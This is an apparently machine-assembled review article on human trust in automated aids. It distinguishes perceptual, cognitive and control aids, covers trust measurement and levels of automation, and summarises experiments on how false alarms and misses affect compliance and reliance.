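# Perceptual, cognitive and control aids: how the kind of automation shapes users' trust

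## What trust in an automated aid is, and how it is measured

An automated aid is a machine or program that does part of a job a person would otherwise do alone. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked when people trust such aids and when they should.

An airliner's cockpit contains perceptual, cognitive and control aids. A perceptual aid warns of something or helps a person recognise a pattern. The ground-proximity alarm is one, and when it sounds, the pilot has seconds to decide whether the danger is real. A cognitive aid forecasts or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a flight computer recommends a route around a storm, and the pilot can compare it with the weather map before accepting or rejecting it. A control aid acts in the person's place, as the autopilot does when it flies the aircraft while the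 pilot watches and takes over if it goes wrong. Trust in the autopilot is much harder to observe than trust in the alarm, because a pilot who trusts the alarm pulls up without first looking for the mountain, while a pilot who trusts the autopilot may do nothing at all.

### Trust is an attitude, dependence is a behaviour

Most of the field now uses the definition Lee and See (2004) gave in *Trust in automation*. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent may be a person or a machine. The uncertainty and the possible harm are both essential. Kohn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that if either is missing, certainty and control take the place of trust.

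Earlier writers disagreed about whether trust is an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See organised these definitions with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while dependence is a behaviour, which means using an aid regardless of how one feels about it. Many papers call this behaviour "reliance", but research on alarms uses that word only for taking no precaution while a warning system is silent, and uses "compliance" for acting as a warning directs when it sounds.

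The last step does not always follow from the second. A pilot who thinks poorly of the autopilot may still switch it on because a runway change and a sick passenger have taken up all their attention. Kohn and colleagues expect this sort of behaviour when workload is high or training is poor. Another pilot may think well of the autopilot but fly by hand because setting it up would take longer than the manoeuvre, or because they trust their own flying even more. An observer who recorded only whether the autopilot was on would wrongly conclude that the first pilot trusted it and the second did not.

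In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the correlations between trust and dependence across experiments that had measured both. The average was .15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that the two share about 2% of their variation. Single results ran from −.23 to .71, though the highest came from an experiment with six people. Imprecise ratings weaken any correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger, but probably not strong enough for one measure to replace the other.

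Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, looked at experiments that deliberately varied an aid's reliability and found that better reliability raised both trust and dependence, but raised trust ratings twice as fast. A manufacturer who improved an alarm and then asked users how much they trusted it would therefore overestimate how much their behavior had changed.

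### What trust rests on

Lee and See grouped the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the aid does, especially how often it has been right. Process is how the aid works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that job. A pilot might trust a storm-routing program because its last fifty routes were good, because it uses fresh radar data, or because its makers designed it for this kind of flight.

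Trust that rests on only one of these grounds is volatile, and one bad route may end it. A pilot who also understands how the aid works has some way to tell a one-off error from a flaw that will recur. Lee and See drew this point largely from research on trust between people, so it is more a well-founded expectation than a finding about machines. The grounds may also develop in a typical order. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 field study of workers adapting to new technology, whose trust began with trial and error, moved on to understanding and ended in a leap of faith.

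Trust also varies between people, and within one person from hour to hour. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and identified three layers of this variation. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, and is shaped partly by culture and age. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the risk, and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. For example, a captain may be wary of computers in general, be more willing to trust one at the end of a long night, and know from years of flying that this particular system performs poorly in crosswinds.

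Disposition matters most before a person has any experience with the aid, and it is a poor guide to who will make mistakes. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Disposition to trust automation also seems to differ from a general tendency to trust people. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that trust in AI applications tended to go with a general tendency to trust machines, but was mostly unrelated to a tendency to trust other people. Occupation also matters. Lee and See cite a 1996 finding that pilots trusted and used automation more than students did, which is relevant because many experiments use students.

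### Trust that fits the aid, and trust that does not

Calibrated trust matches how well the aid performs in the situation at hand. A pilot with calibrated trust glances at the autopilot occasionally in calm cruising flight and watches it closely on a gusty approach that it handles badly. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes enough when the aid's ability changes, and specificity, meaning that it applies to the right function at the right moment. With specific trust, a fault in one autopilot mode lowers the pilot's trust in that mode but not in the modes that still work.

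Misuse is relying on an aid more than is warranted. For example, when an automated navigation system failed aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is failing to use an aid that would help. Some paper-mill operators did this when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

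Complacency is checking an automated process less than its failures warrant. A pilot who no longer compares the autopilot's altitude with the altimeter has become complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A commission error is following an aid's advice when it is wrong, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because the software suggests another. A doctor who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing has made an omission error.

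In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part, rather than simply as results of too much or too little trust. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not eliminate automation bias either. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a pilot can hold a sensible opinion of the autopilot and still fail to monitor it, and asking for that opinion will not reveal the problem.

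### Questionnaires, behaviour and gaze

Kohn and colleagues counted thirty ways researchers had measured trust in automation. In some, researchers ask people about their trust. In others, they observe people's behavior or record bodily signs, of which gaze direction is the most established.

The best-known questionnaire is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Researchers more commonly make up their own questions for one experiment, often just a single question, which makes results hard to compare. Questionnaires are easy to give and suit any kind of aid. But because they interrupt the task, researchers tend to give the longer ones at the end, when people must sum up in one number an attitude that may have changed several times.

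Work since 2025 has addressed some of these problems. McGrath and colleagues cut the checklist to three statements, which makes it short enough to repeat during a task. Other researchers have questioned whether the full checklist measures only one thing. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) reports that answers to an established trust questionnaire fall into two groups, trust and distrust. If the two are separate, a single average cannot show that someone both finds an aid competent and is suspicious of it. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups in the checklist, but warned that the negative wording of some statements could produce the same pattern. Kopka and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire about AI-generated health advice that scores trust and distrust separately.

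A better questionnaire still measures an attitude. In their first two experiments, McGrath and colleagues had 540 people from an online panel read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, and then rate their trust in it and their intention to use it. Trust scores clearly separated the good systems from the bad, and statistical models that included those scores explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. That is far more than Patton's 2%, but nobody in these experiments used the systems. Participants rated a description twice in one sitting, both times on a seven-point scale, and "I can trust the AI assistant" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour. In such tests the link is often weaker, as Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found in *The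 Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, which observed 17 military aviators in a simulated task.

Researchers can record users' behaviour instead of asking them questions. Without interrupting the user, a computer can log how often they follow an aid's advice, double-check it, hand over a task or take back control. But the log doesn't record the reasons for these actions. A busy person may follow every recommendation because they have no time to do anything else, and a person facing high stakes may work alone despite trusting the aid.

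Simple counts of agreement can also include people who reached the same answer as the aid independently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe this problem in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI. To address it, 20 of the experiments had participants first decide alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Many of these studies report both how often people switch to the aid's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

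Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as healthy or not and at first disagrees with the software on 20. The software is right on 12 of those, and the radiologist switches to its answer on 9, or 75%. The software is wrong on the other 8, and the radiologist keeps the correct answer on only 4, or 50%. The final answers match the software's on 93 of the 100 scans, which looks like healthy cooperation even though the radiologist gave up half of the correct judgements the software contradicted.

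This method is probably the best behavioural one available for aids that give advice, but the evidence for it is limited. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. People must also commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas many working aids display their output from the start.

Measuring gaze seems to avoid both sets of problems, since eye trackers record it continuously and people need not explain themselves. Researchers usually assume that someone who keeps looking at an automated process does not trust it. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and this kind of monitoring, about twice as strong as the link between trust and dependence. But that average is weak evidence, because it comes from three correlations in two experiments, with 35 and 6 participants.

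Glances can also be interpreted in more than one way. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a simulator. Drivers watched the road while driving manually, but when the car drove itself they looked for long stretches at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, coming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. On the usual assumption, those looks were checks on the automation and a sign of low trust. Cai and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that drivers with more trust would look at the tablet and neglect the mirror and speedometer. Eye tracking alone cannot show which interpretation is correct. Other physiological measures are further from routine use. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure. *Inferring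 trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) explores brain and pupil recordings but describes self-report as still the main method.

Recent work has mostly measured trust separately from related judgements and behaviour. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge the reasoning that AI systems display, gives separate scores for whether participants spot an error, agree with the verdict and would trust the system again. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, also separates trust from behaviour, and argues that a high or low trust score cannot by itself show good judgement.

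Trust is also hard to compare across different kinds of aid. A user who doubts a recommendation can simply reject it, but one who doubts an autopilot has to decide whether to take over the whole task, perhaps quickly and while doing other work. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the two behaviours may not be comparable. If a pilot accepts nine route recommendations in ten and takes over from the autopilot on one flight in ten, it doesn't follow that the pilot trusts the two aids equally.

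## How the three kinds of aid are told apart

A perceptual aid leaves most of the job to the person, a cognitive aid leaves the person to decide, and a control aid leaves the person to supervise. Suppose a ship's officer is on watch and another vessel is on course to hit the ship. A perceptual aid sounds an alarm or highlights the vessel on the radar screen. The officer still has to notice the signal, check that the danger is real, choose a manoeuvre and steer. A cognitive aid forecasts that the ships will collide in eight minutes, or recommends a turn of twenty degrees to starboard, and the officer decides whether to believe the forecast or take the advice. A control aid makes the turn itself, while the officer watches for problems and takes the helm if necessary.

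A perceptual aid reports only what is there now. Once a machine forecasts something or picks a response, it is a cognitive aid.

The classification depends on what the machine does, not on how people use it. An officer who makes every recommended turn without looking at the radar has in practice given up the decision. The officer now depends more on the machine, but it is still a cognitive aid. If heavy dependence turned a cognitive aid into a control aid, researchers could not compare how much people depend on each.

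### Similar divisions in aviation and robotics

It is unclear who first grouped automated aids under these three names. An early statistical review of trust in robots, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), instead grouped influences on trust by whether they came from the robot, the human or the surroundings. It left out experiments on decision aids because robots can move about and act on the world in ways that decision aids cannot. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Billings and colleagues, 2014) compared those results with the evidence on automation in general.

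The closest official counterpart to these three kinds of aid is in the 2003 design standard of the FAA, the United States aviation regulator. The standard has separate rules for information automation, decision aids and control automation. Information automation gathers and combines data, for instance by filtering them or estimating their reliability. Decision aids narrow a choice to a few options or suggest one. Control automation carries out actions "with some level of autonomy". These categories closely resemble perceptual, cognitive and control aids, except that the FAA also expects decision aids to notify users of meaningful patterns and events. Pointing out a pattern is what a perceptual aid does, so an FAA decision aid can be both perceptual and cognitive.

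In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, NASA researchers Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) use a simpler split between information automation, which prepares and presents information for the crew, and control automation, such as an autopilot. They also divide a pilot's thinking into a front end, where the pilot works out what is happening and what may happen next, and a back end, where the pilot chooses a response. Cognitive aids support both phases, since a forecast helps with the front end and a recommendation with the back end. Information and control automation also overlap, because Mosier and colleagues note that information automation sometimes makes decisions and carries out actions.

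### Four stages, ten levels and the degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the best-known scheme, which has four categories, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Researchers still use their model, which *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites.

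The four-stage model starts from how people handle information. A person senses something, perceives what it is, decides what to do and responds. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) explains that each step depends on the one before, and that a machine can take over any of them. The machine's stages are called information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. At an airport checkpoint, for example, a scanner acquires an image of a bag, and software analyses the image and marks a shape that looks like a gun. A more advanced system might also select a decision, by recommending that staff open the bag, and implement an action, by diverting the bag to a separate belt.

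The three kinds of aid fit this model least well at information analysis. The mark on the X-ray image and a weather forecast are both products of analysis, but the mark is a perceptual aid because it concerns what is in the bag now, while the forecast is a cognitive aid because it concerns the future. A suggested diagnosis is closer to the mark, since it names a condition the patient already has. In many illnesses, though, the diagnosis almost completely determines the treatment, so a doctor who accepts it has little left to decide.

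Stages describe which part of a job the machine does, while levels describe how much of that part it does. Mosier and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale that the engineer Thomas Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the person makes every decision. The computer offers all the alternatives at level 2, some of them at level 3 and only one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and is less likely at each level to tell the person, and at level 10 it acts alone. Levels 2 to 4 describe cognitive aids and levels 6 to 10 describe control aids. The scale doesn't distinguish a perceptual aid from having no aid. A smoke alarm, for example, offers no alternatives, so it would be at level 1.

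A system's rank depends on the criteria a scale uses. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) presents a rival scale, also with ten levels, based on who generates the options, who chooses between them and who carries out the choice. At level 3, the person generates the options and chooses one, and the computer carries it out. An autopilot flying a heading the pilot has set therefore ranks near the bottom, even though the machine does all the flying. The same number can mean different things on the two scales, and Mosier and colleagues observe that Sheridan's level 3 resembles Endsley and Kaber's level 7.

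Christopher Wickens and others later combined stages and levels into a single idea, the degree of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or works at a later stage. Mosier and colleagues give examples of low and high levels at each stage. For analysis, a display that merges several readings is low and a suggested diagnosis is high. For decision selection, a list of options is low and a command is high. For action, a machine that acts only with consent is low and one that acts without it is high.

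Degree of automation ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, one machine might diagnose a fault entirely on its own, while another closes a valve only when the operator confirms. The first does more within its stage, but the second works at a later stage, and the definition doesn't specify which has the higher degree. Some researchers avoid the problem by using only two levels. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, treats an aid that diagnoses the current state as lower in degree than one that also advises what to do.

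This classification matters for trust because a person who has given up more of the job has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Akash and colleagues point out that aids for acquiring and analysing information can improve performance even when they are right only about 70% of the time. They argue that calibrated trust matters more once a machine proposes decisions or carries out actions. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) describes the boundary between analysis and decision selection as critical, because unreliable automation does more harm past that point.

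| Kind of aid | What the person still does | Nearest stages | Usual degree of automation | Nearest FAA term | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Notices, checks, decides and acts | Information acquisition and part of information analysis | Low | Information automation | The FAA also expects decision aids to point out patterns and events |
| Cognitive | Decides and acts | Decision selection and part of information analysis | Middle | Decision aid | Forecasts belong to analysis, recommendations to decision selection |
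| Control | Supervises and steps in | Action implementation | High | Control automation | A simple autopilot acts but makes none of the pilot's decisions |

### The same label for different aids

Studies sometimes use the same name for different kinds of aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, studied an alarm system, which is a perceptual aid. Pak and colleagues used "decision automation" for the last two of the four stages together, and one of their examples was a pacemaker that adjusts a patient's heart rate, which is a control aid. The term makes sense within each study, because an alarm decides whether a signal is present and a pacemaker decides how fast the heart should beat. But pooling the two studies as evidence about "decision automation" would mix aids from opposite ends of the range.

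"Cognitive aid" is just as ambiguous. McLaughlin and Byrne (2020), in *A Fundamental Cognitive Taxonomy for Cognition Aids*, found that existing classifications label such aids by their surface features, so checklists count as one type even though they can support people in many different ways. In medicine, "decision support" covers all three kinds of aid. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, applies the term to dosing aids, threshold-based alerts and early prescription software that could automatically intercept dangerous drug combinations. A dosing aid is cognitive, an alert is perceptual, and software that blocks a prescription is a control aid.

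Some critics object to the whole approach. Mosier and colleagues report the complaint that levels of automation, and by extension degrees, emphasise dividing work between people and machines and neglect how they could work together. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. This criticism also applies to a division into three kinds. A researcher who knows that an aid is cognitive knows what its user has to judge, but cannot predict from that whether the user will judge well.

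### Products that change kind

Many products contain more than one kind of aid, and some switch between kinds within seconds. Satellite navigation is mostly a cognitive aid, because it forecasts the time of arrival and recommends a route. The moving dot on the map is a perceptual aid, since it helps drivers recognise where they are. A spoken "turn left" is a recommendation, even though it sounds like an order, because the driver makes the turn and can ignore the instruction.

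Automatic emergency braking goes straight from perceptual aid to control aid. The car first warns of an obstacle, and the driver can brake, steer or decide that the warning is false. If the driver does nothing and the gap keeps closing, the car brakes. This change makes trust harder to measure, because a driver who ignores the warning may distrust it, or may trust the brakes so much that responding seems unnecessary.

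Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first announces nearby traffic, as a perceptual aid would. If the other aircraft keeps closing in, the system orders a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb". It is then acting as a cognitive aid, because it has chosen between climbing and descending while the pilot still flies the aircraft. However, the pilot has little part in the decision, because there are only seconds to respond and standard procedures require pilots to obey unless doing so would be dangerous. The order also fits poorly into the FAA's category of decision aids, which should give people information to judge for themselves instead of commands. On some Airbus models the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre, which makes the system a control aid.

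Although the ground-proximity alarm also gives what sounds like an order, "pull up", it is a perceptual aid. The response is always the same, so the system only detects whether the ground is dangerously close and does not choose a manoeuvre. But when each warning has one fixed response, "there is danger" and "do this" mean nearly the same thing. That may be why some researchers classify alarms under decisions and others under information.

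Some experiments combine perceptual and cognitive aid too closely to separate them. Akash and colleagues had people search simulated buildings for gunmen with the help of a robot. Searching in light armour was quicker, but anyone who met gunmen while wearing it would be injured and need 20 seconds to recover. Before each search, the robot reported whether gunmen were present and recommended light or heavy armour. A participant who put on heavy armour may have trusted the report, the recommendation or both.

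People sometimes tell the kinds of aid apart in real emergencies. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed a long series of faults and actions for the crew to take. According to Mosier and colleagues, the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with these alerts, and the instructions often repeated actions they had already completed while a fuel leak was unbalancing the aircraft. Eventually the crew set the recommended actions aside and worked out which systems were still usable. They could reject the advice without concluding that the fault reports were wrong.

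An insulin pump can contain all three kinds of aid. A basic pump delivers insulin at a rate the wearer has programmed, which makes it a control aid with little discretion. Many newer systems add a glucose sensor whose alarm warns of low blood sugar (a perceptual aid), a calculator that recommends a dose before a meal (a cognitive aid), and a program that adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself (a control aid with more discretion). The wearer decides whether to accept the recommended dose, but while they sleep the pump adjusts the background supply unsupervised, unless its alarm wakes them.

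AI assistants can go through the same sequence in one conversation. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger asks an assistant to arrange a replacement. The assistant finds the cancellation notice in the passenger's emails, recommends another flight and buys the ticket. If it asks for approval before paying, it is at level 5 of Sheridan's scale, between offering one option and acting unless someone objects. Mosier and colleagues count acting after consent as a low level of action implementation. It is perhaps clearest to treat the assistant as a cognitive aid until the passenger approves and as a control aid afterwards, because the passenger needs to check both whether the recommended flight is a good choice and whether the assistant bought the ticket it recommended.

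### How unevenly researchers have studied them

Most research on trust has studied decision selection, one of the four stages of automation. Pak and colleagues reproduce a count from Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, which sorted 127 studies by the stage of the automation they used. Two studies (1.6%) concerned information acquisition, 25 (19.7%) information analysis, 95 (74.8%) decision selection and five (3.9%) action implementation. Hoff and Bashir suggested that automation which selects decisions attracts more research because it is complex and opaque, and so may require more trust. Pak and colleagues add that it may also be because much of the research took place in military and industrial settings, where saving time on decisions is valuable.

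The same review's count of studies by product shows that cognitive aids made up less than three-quarters of the research. In that count, 31 studies used aids for identifying friend or enemy in combat, 11 used weapon detectors for luggage, nine used other target-identification aids and nine used collision warnings. These 60 studies used products that identify, detect or warn, which is mainly what perceptual aids do. Yet the review placed only 27 studies in the first two stages, so it must have placed at least 33 of the 60 in the later stages. At least 28 of those must be in decision selection, because action implementation contains only five studies altogether.

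Roughly 47% of the studies used perceptual aids, judging by the type of product. Another 25% used general decision aids and route planners, which are more clearly cognitive. The remaining 28% used systems for managing faults and monitoring tasks, or miscellaneous products, and these could be any of the three kinds. The figures are approximate because a product's name does not show everything it did in an experiment. For example, a combat identification aid may only label a figure as friendly, or it may also advise a soldier whether to shoot.

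Control aids are rare in both counts. Only five studies examined action implementation, and none of the named product types is clearly a control aid. The review dates from 2015, and experiments on self-driving cars, such as the simulator study by Cai and colleagues, have since added to the evidence.

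## Perceptual aids: warnings and help in recognising patterns

Perceptual aids are easier to evaluate than cognitive or control aids. In baggage screening, for example, a suitcase either contains a weapon or does not, so an experimenter can measure how often the aid was right, how often its user was right, and whether they did better together.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose software examines X-ray images of bags at an airport and sounds an alarm when it detects a weapon. If a bag contains a weapon, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the bag is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

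The software gives each image a score for how much its contents resemble a weapon, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Guns usually score higher than hairdryers, but some hairdryers score higher than some guns, so every threshold produces errors. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of problem, separates the threshold from the software's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell weapons from harmless objects. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives the usual formula:

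d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here d′ is sensitivity, H is the share of weapons that set off the alarm, and FA is the share of harmless bags that do. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the software is guessing. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different quantity.)

Suppose the software screens 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 95 weapons and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The software raises no alarm for the other 9,410 bags, and 99.95% of them contain no weapon.

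Most of the software's alarms are false because weapons are rare, not because it detects them poorly. Its d′ is about 3.3, and if half the bags contained weapons, 95% of its alarms would be real. Most of the experiments below put a target in half of their trials, so their participants received much more believable alarms than a real security officer would.

Raising the threshold makes alarms more believable without making the software more sensitive. If only 1% of harmless bags set off the alarm, the software would catch about 83 weapons and raise 99 false alarms, so 46% of alarms would be real. But it would miss 17 weapons instead of 5. Wiczorek and Meyer note that designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible.

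### Compliance and reliance

A security officer who uses this software has to judge whether to trust it both when it sounds an alarm and when it stays silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance in articles published in 2001 and 2004. An officer shows compliance by opening a bag because the alarm sounded, and reliance by letting a bag pass with barely a glance because no alarm sounded.

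A sensible officer would base compliance on how often the alarms are right (16%) and reliance on how often the silence is right (99.95%). An officer asked for a single trust rating would have to combine the two. Opening a bag takes a few minutes and a missed gun may kill people, so it makes sense to open every flagged bag even though five in six are harmless. But after enough harmless bags, the officer may respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

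Officers can also check the image themselves before deciding. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and treated this cross-checking as separate from following or ignoring the aid. People more often followed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were right (a slope of .74), and more often accepted silence when more of the silences were right (.89). Cross-checking fell as the aid improved. The fall seemed steeper for silence (−.90) than for alarms (−.52), but that difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

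### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

If people judged alarms and silence separately, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Researchers have tested this prediction several times but disagree about whether it holds.

In an early test, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints, search the ground for targets and watch four gauges, helped by an alarm that sounded when it detected a fault. More misses reduced only the pilots' reliance on the alarm's silence, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both that reliance and their compliance when it sounded. The evidence was weak, however, because each pilot typically met only two or three errors of one type. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, ran a similar simulation with eye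 tracking and aids that were either perfect or 60% reliable. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect expected of frequent misses.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test, which was also published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if its value left a safe range. Each completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no aid. In the other three, a recorded voice announced when the gauge had left its range. One voice was always right, one gave 32 false alarms but no misses, and one missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told students whether their aid was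 perfect and, if not, which error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Seconds to respond to a true alarm | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Tracking error before any alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 | 3.03 | 131 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 | 3.20 | 98 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 | 2.04 | 243 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 | 2.61 | 182 |

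(For the group without an aid, the response time comes from the same failures that the other groups heard announced. The text of the 2006 report gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, since it also describes the perfect aid as an improvement.)

The effects of misses matched the theory's predictions. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid, so their compliance was intact. Their tracking was worse because they kept checking the gauge in case the aid had missed a failure. They wrongly accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed.

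False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to look at the gauge until an alarm sounded. Surprisingly, they still tracked the ball far worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials without an alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

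Dixon and colleagues offered several explanations for this. Frequent alarms may distract people. Students may also have noticed false alarms more than misses and decided that the aid was generally poor, without considering which of its outputs they could believe. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubted the last explanation because preparing should have made students decide faster, but they were slower. I think it deserves more weight than they gave it. The aid sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who heard nothing could be fairly sure an alarm was coming, and looking early would have been reasonable even for someone who fully trusted the silence.

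Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found a clean separation: false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, and misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. Each participant used one version that was 90% reliable and another that was 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for half the participants and mostly misses for the other half. In Schuler's experiment, with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants also adjusted to alarms and to silence independently.

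The less reliable aids in both the 2006 and 2017 studies were right 60% of the time, so reliability alone can't explain the disagreement. The way reliance was measured might explain it, because Dixon and colleagues inferred reliance from errors in a tracking task, which any distraction would increase. The safest conclusion is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, as all of these experiments found. It is still unclear whether false alarms also reduce reliance, and the answer may depend on how often the alarm sounds.

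### How much of this is trust

The 2017 experiment also tested whether the system's errors changed people's behaviour by changing their trust. Participants rated the warning system on its performance, how it works and what it is for, the three grounds for trust that Lee and See describe. Chancey and colleagues found that false alarms did change compliance by changing trust. The evidence suggested that misses did not affect reliance in this way, so people who checked the instruments more often after misses were apparently not doing so because they trusted the system less.

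Chancey and colleagues therefore reject the idea that compliance reflects one type of trust and reliance another. They argue that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice about whether to depend on the aid and doing so carries some risk. An alarm forces such a choice, but when the aid is silent, a person may let their attention drift without deciding anything. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency is largely a matter of attention.

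Chancey and colleagues did find that, when participants were under higher risk, one ground of trust, people's understanding of how the system works, linked false alarms to reliance. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports an experiment with the same design and describes a chain in which false alarms first lower people's opinion of the system's performance, then their trust on the other grounds, and finally both behaviours. So false alarms may reduce reliance a little through trust, even if the overall effect is too small to detect. Chancey's earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* (2013), warned against assuming that trust is the main cause of how people respond to alarms.

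Wiczorek and Meyer found nearly the opposite pattern. In their experiment, people who trusted an alarm system more before the test relied more on it when it raised no alarm (a correlation of .31), but trust did not predict compliance with its alarms. Their task was different because participants had nothing else to do and had to judge every item, whether or not the aid raised an alarm. Accepting a "pass" was therefore as deliberate as accepting an alarm. That may explain the difference in results, but nobody has tested it directly.

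People may also fail to notice how much an aid's errors affect them. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) studied aids that help soldiers find and identify vehicles. Whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms strongly affected how well people performed but had less effect on their trust ratings. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision alarm, and those who had experienced its errors more recently trusted it less. Participants who had driven real farm vehicles depended less on the alarm.

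### Using a good aid too little and a poor one too much

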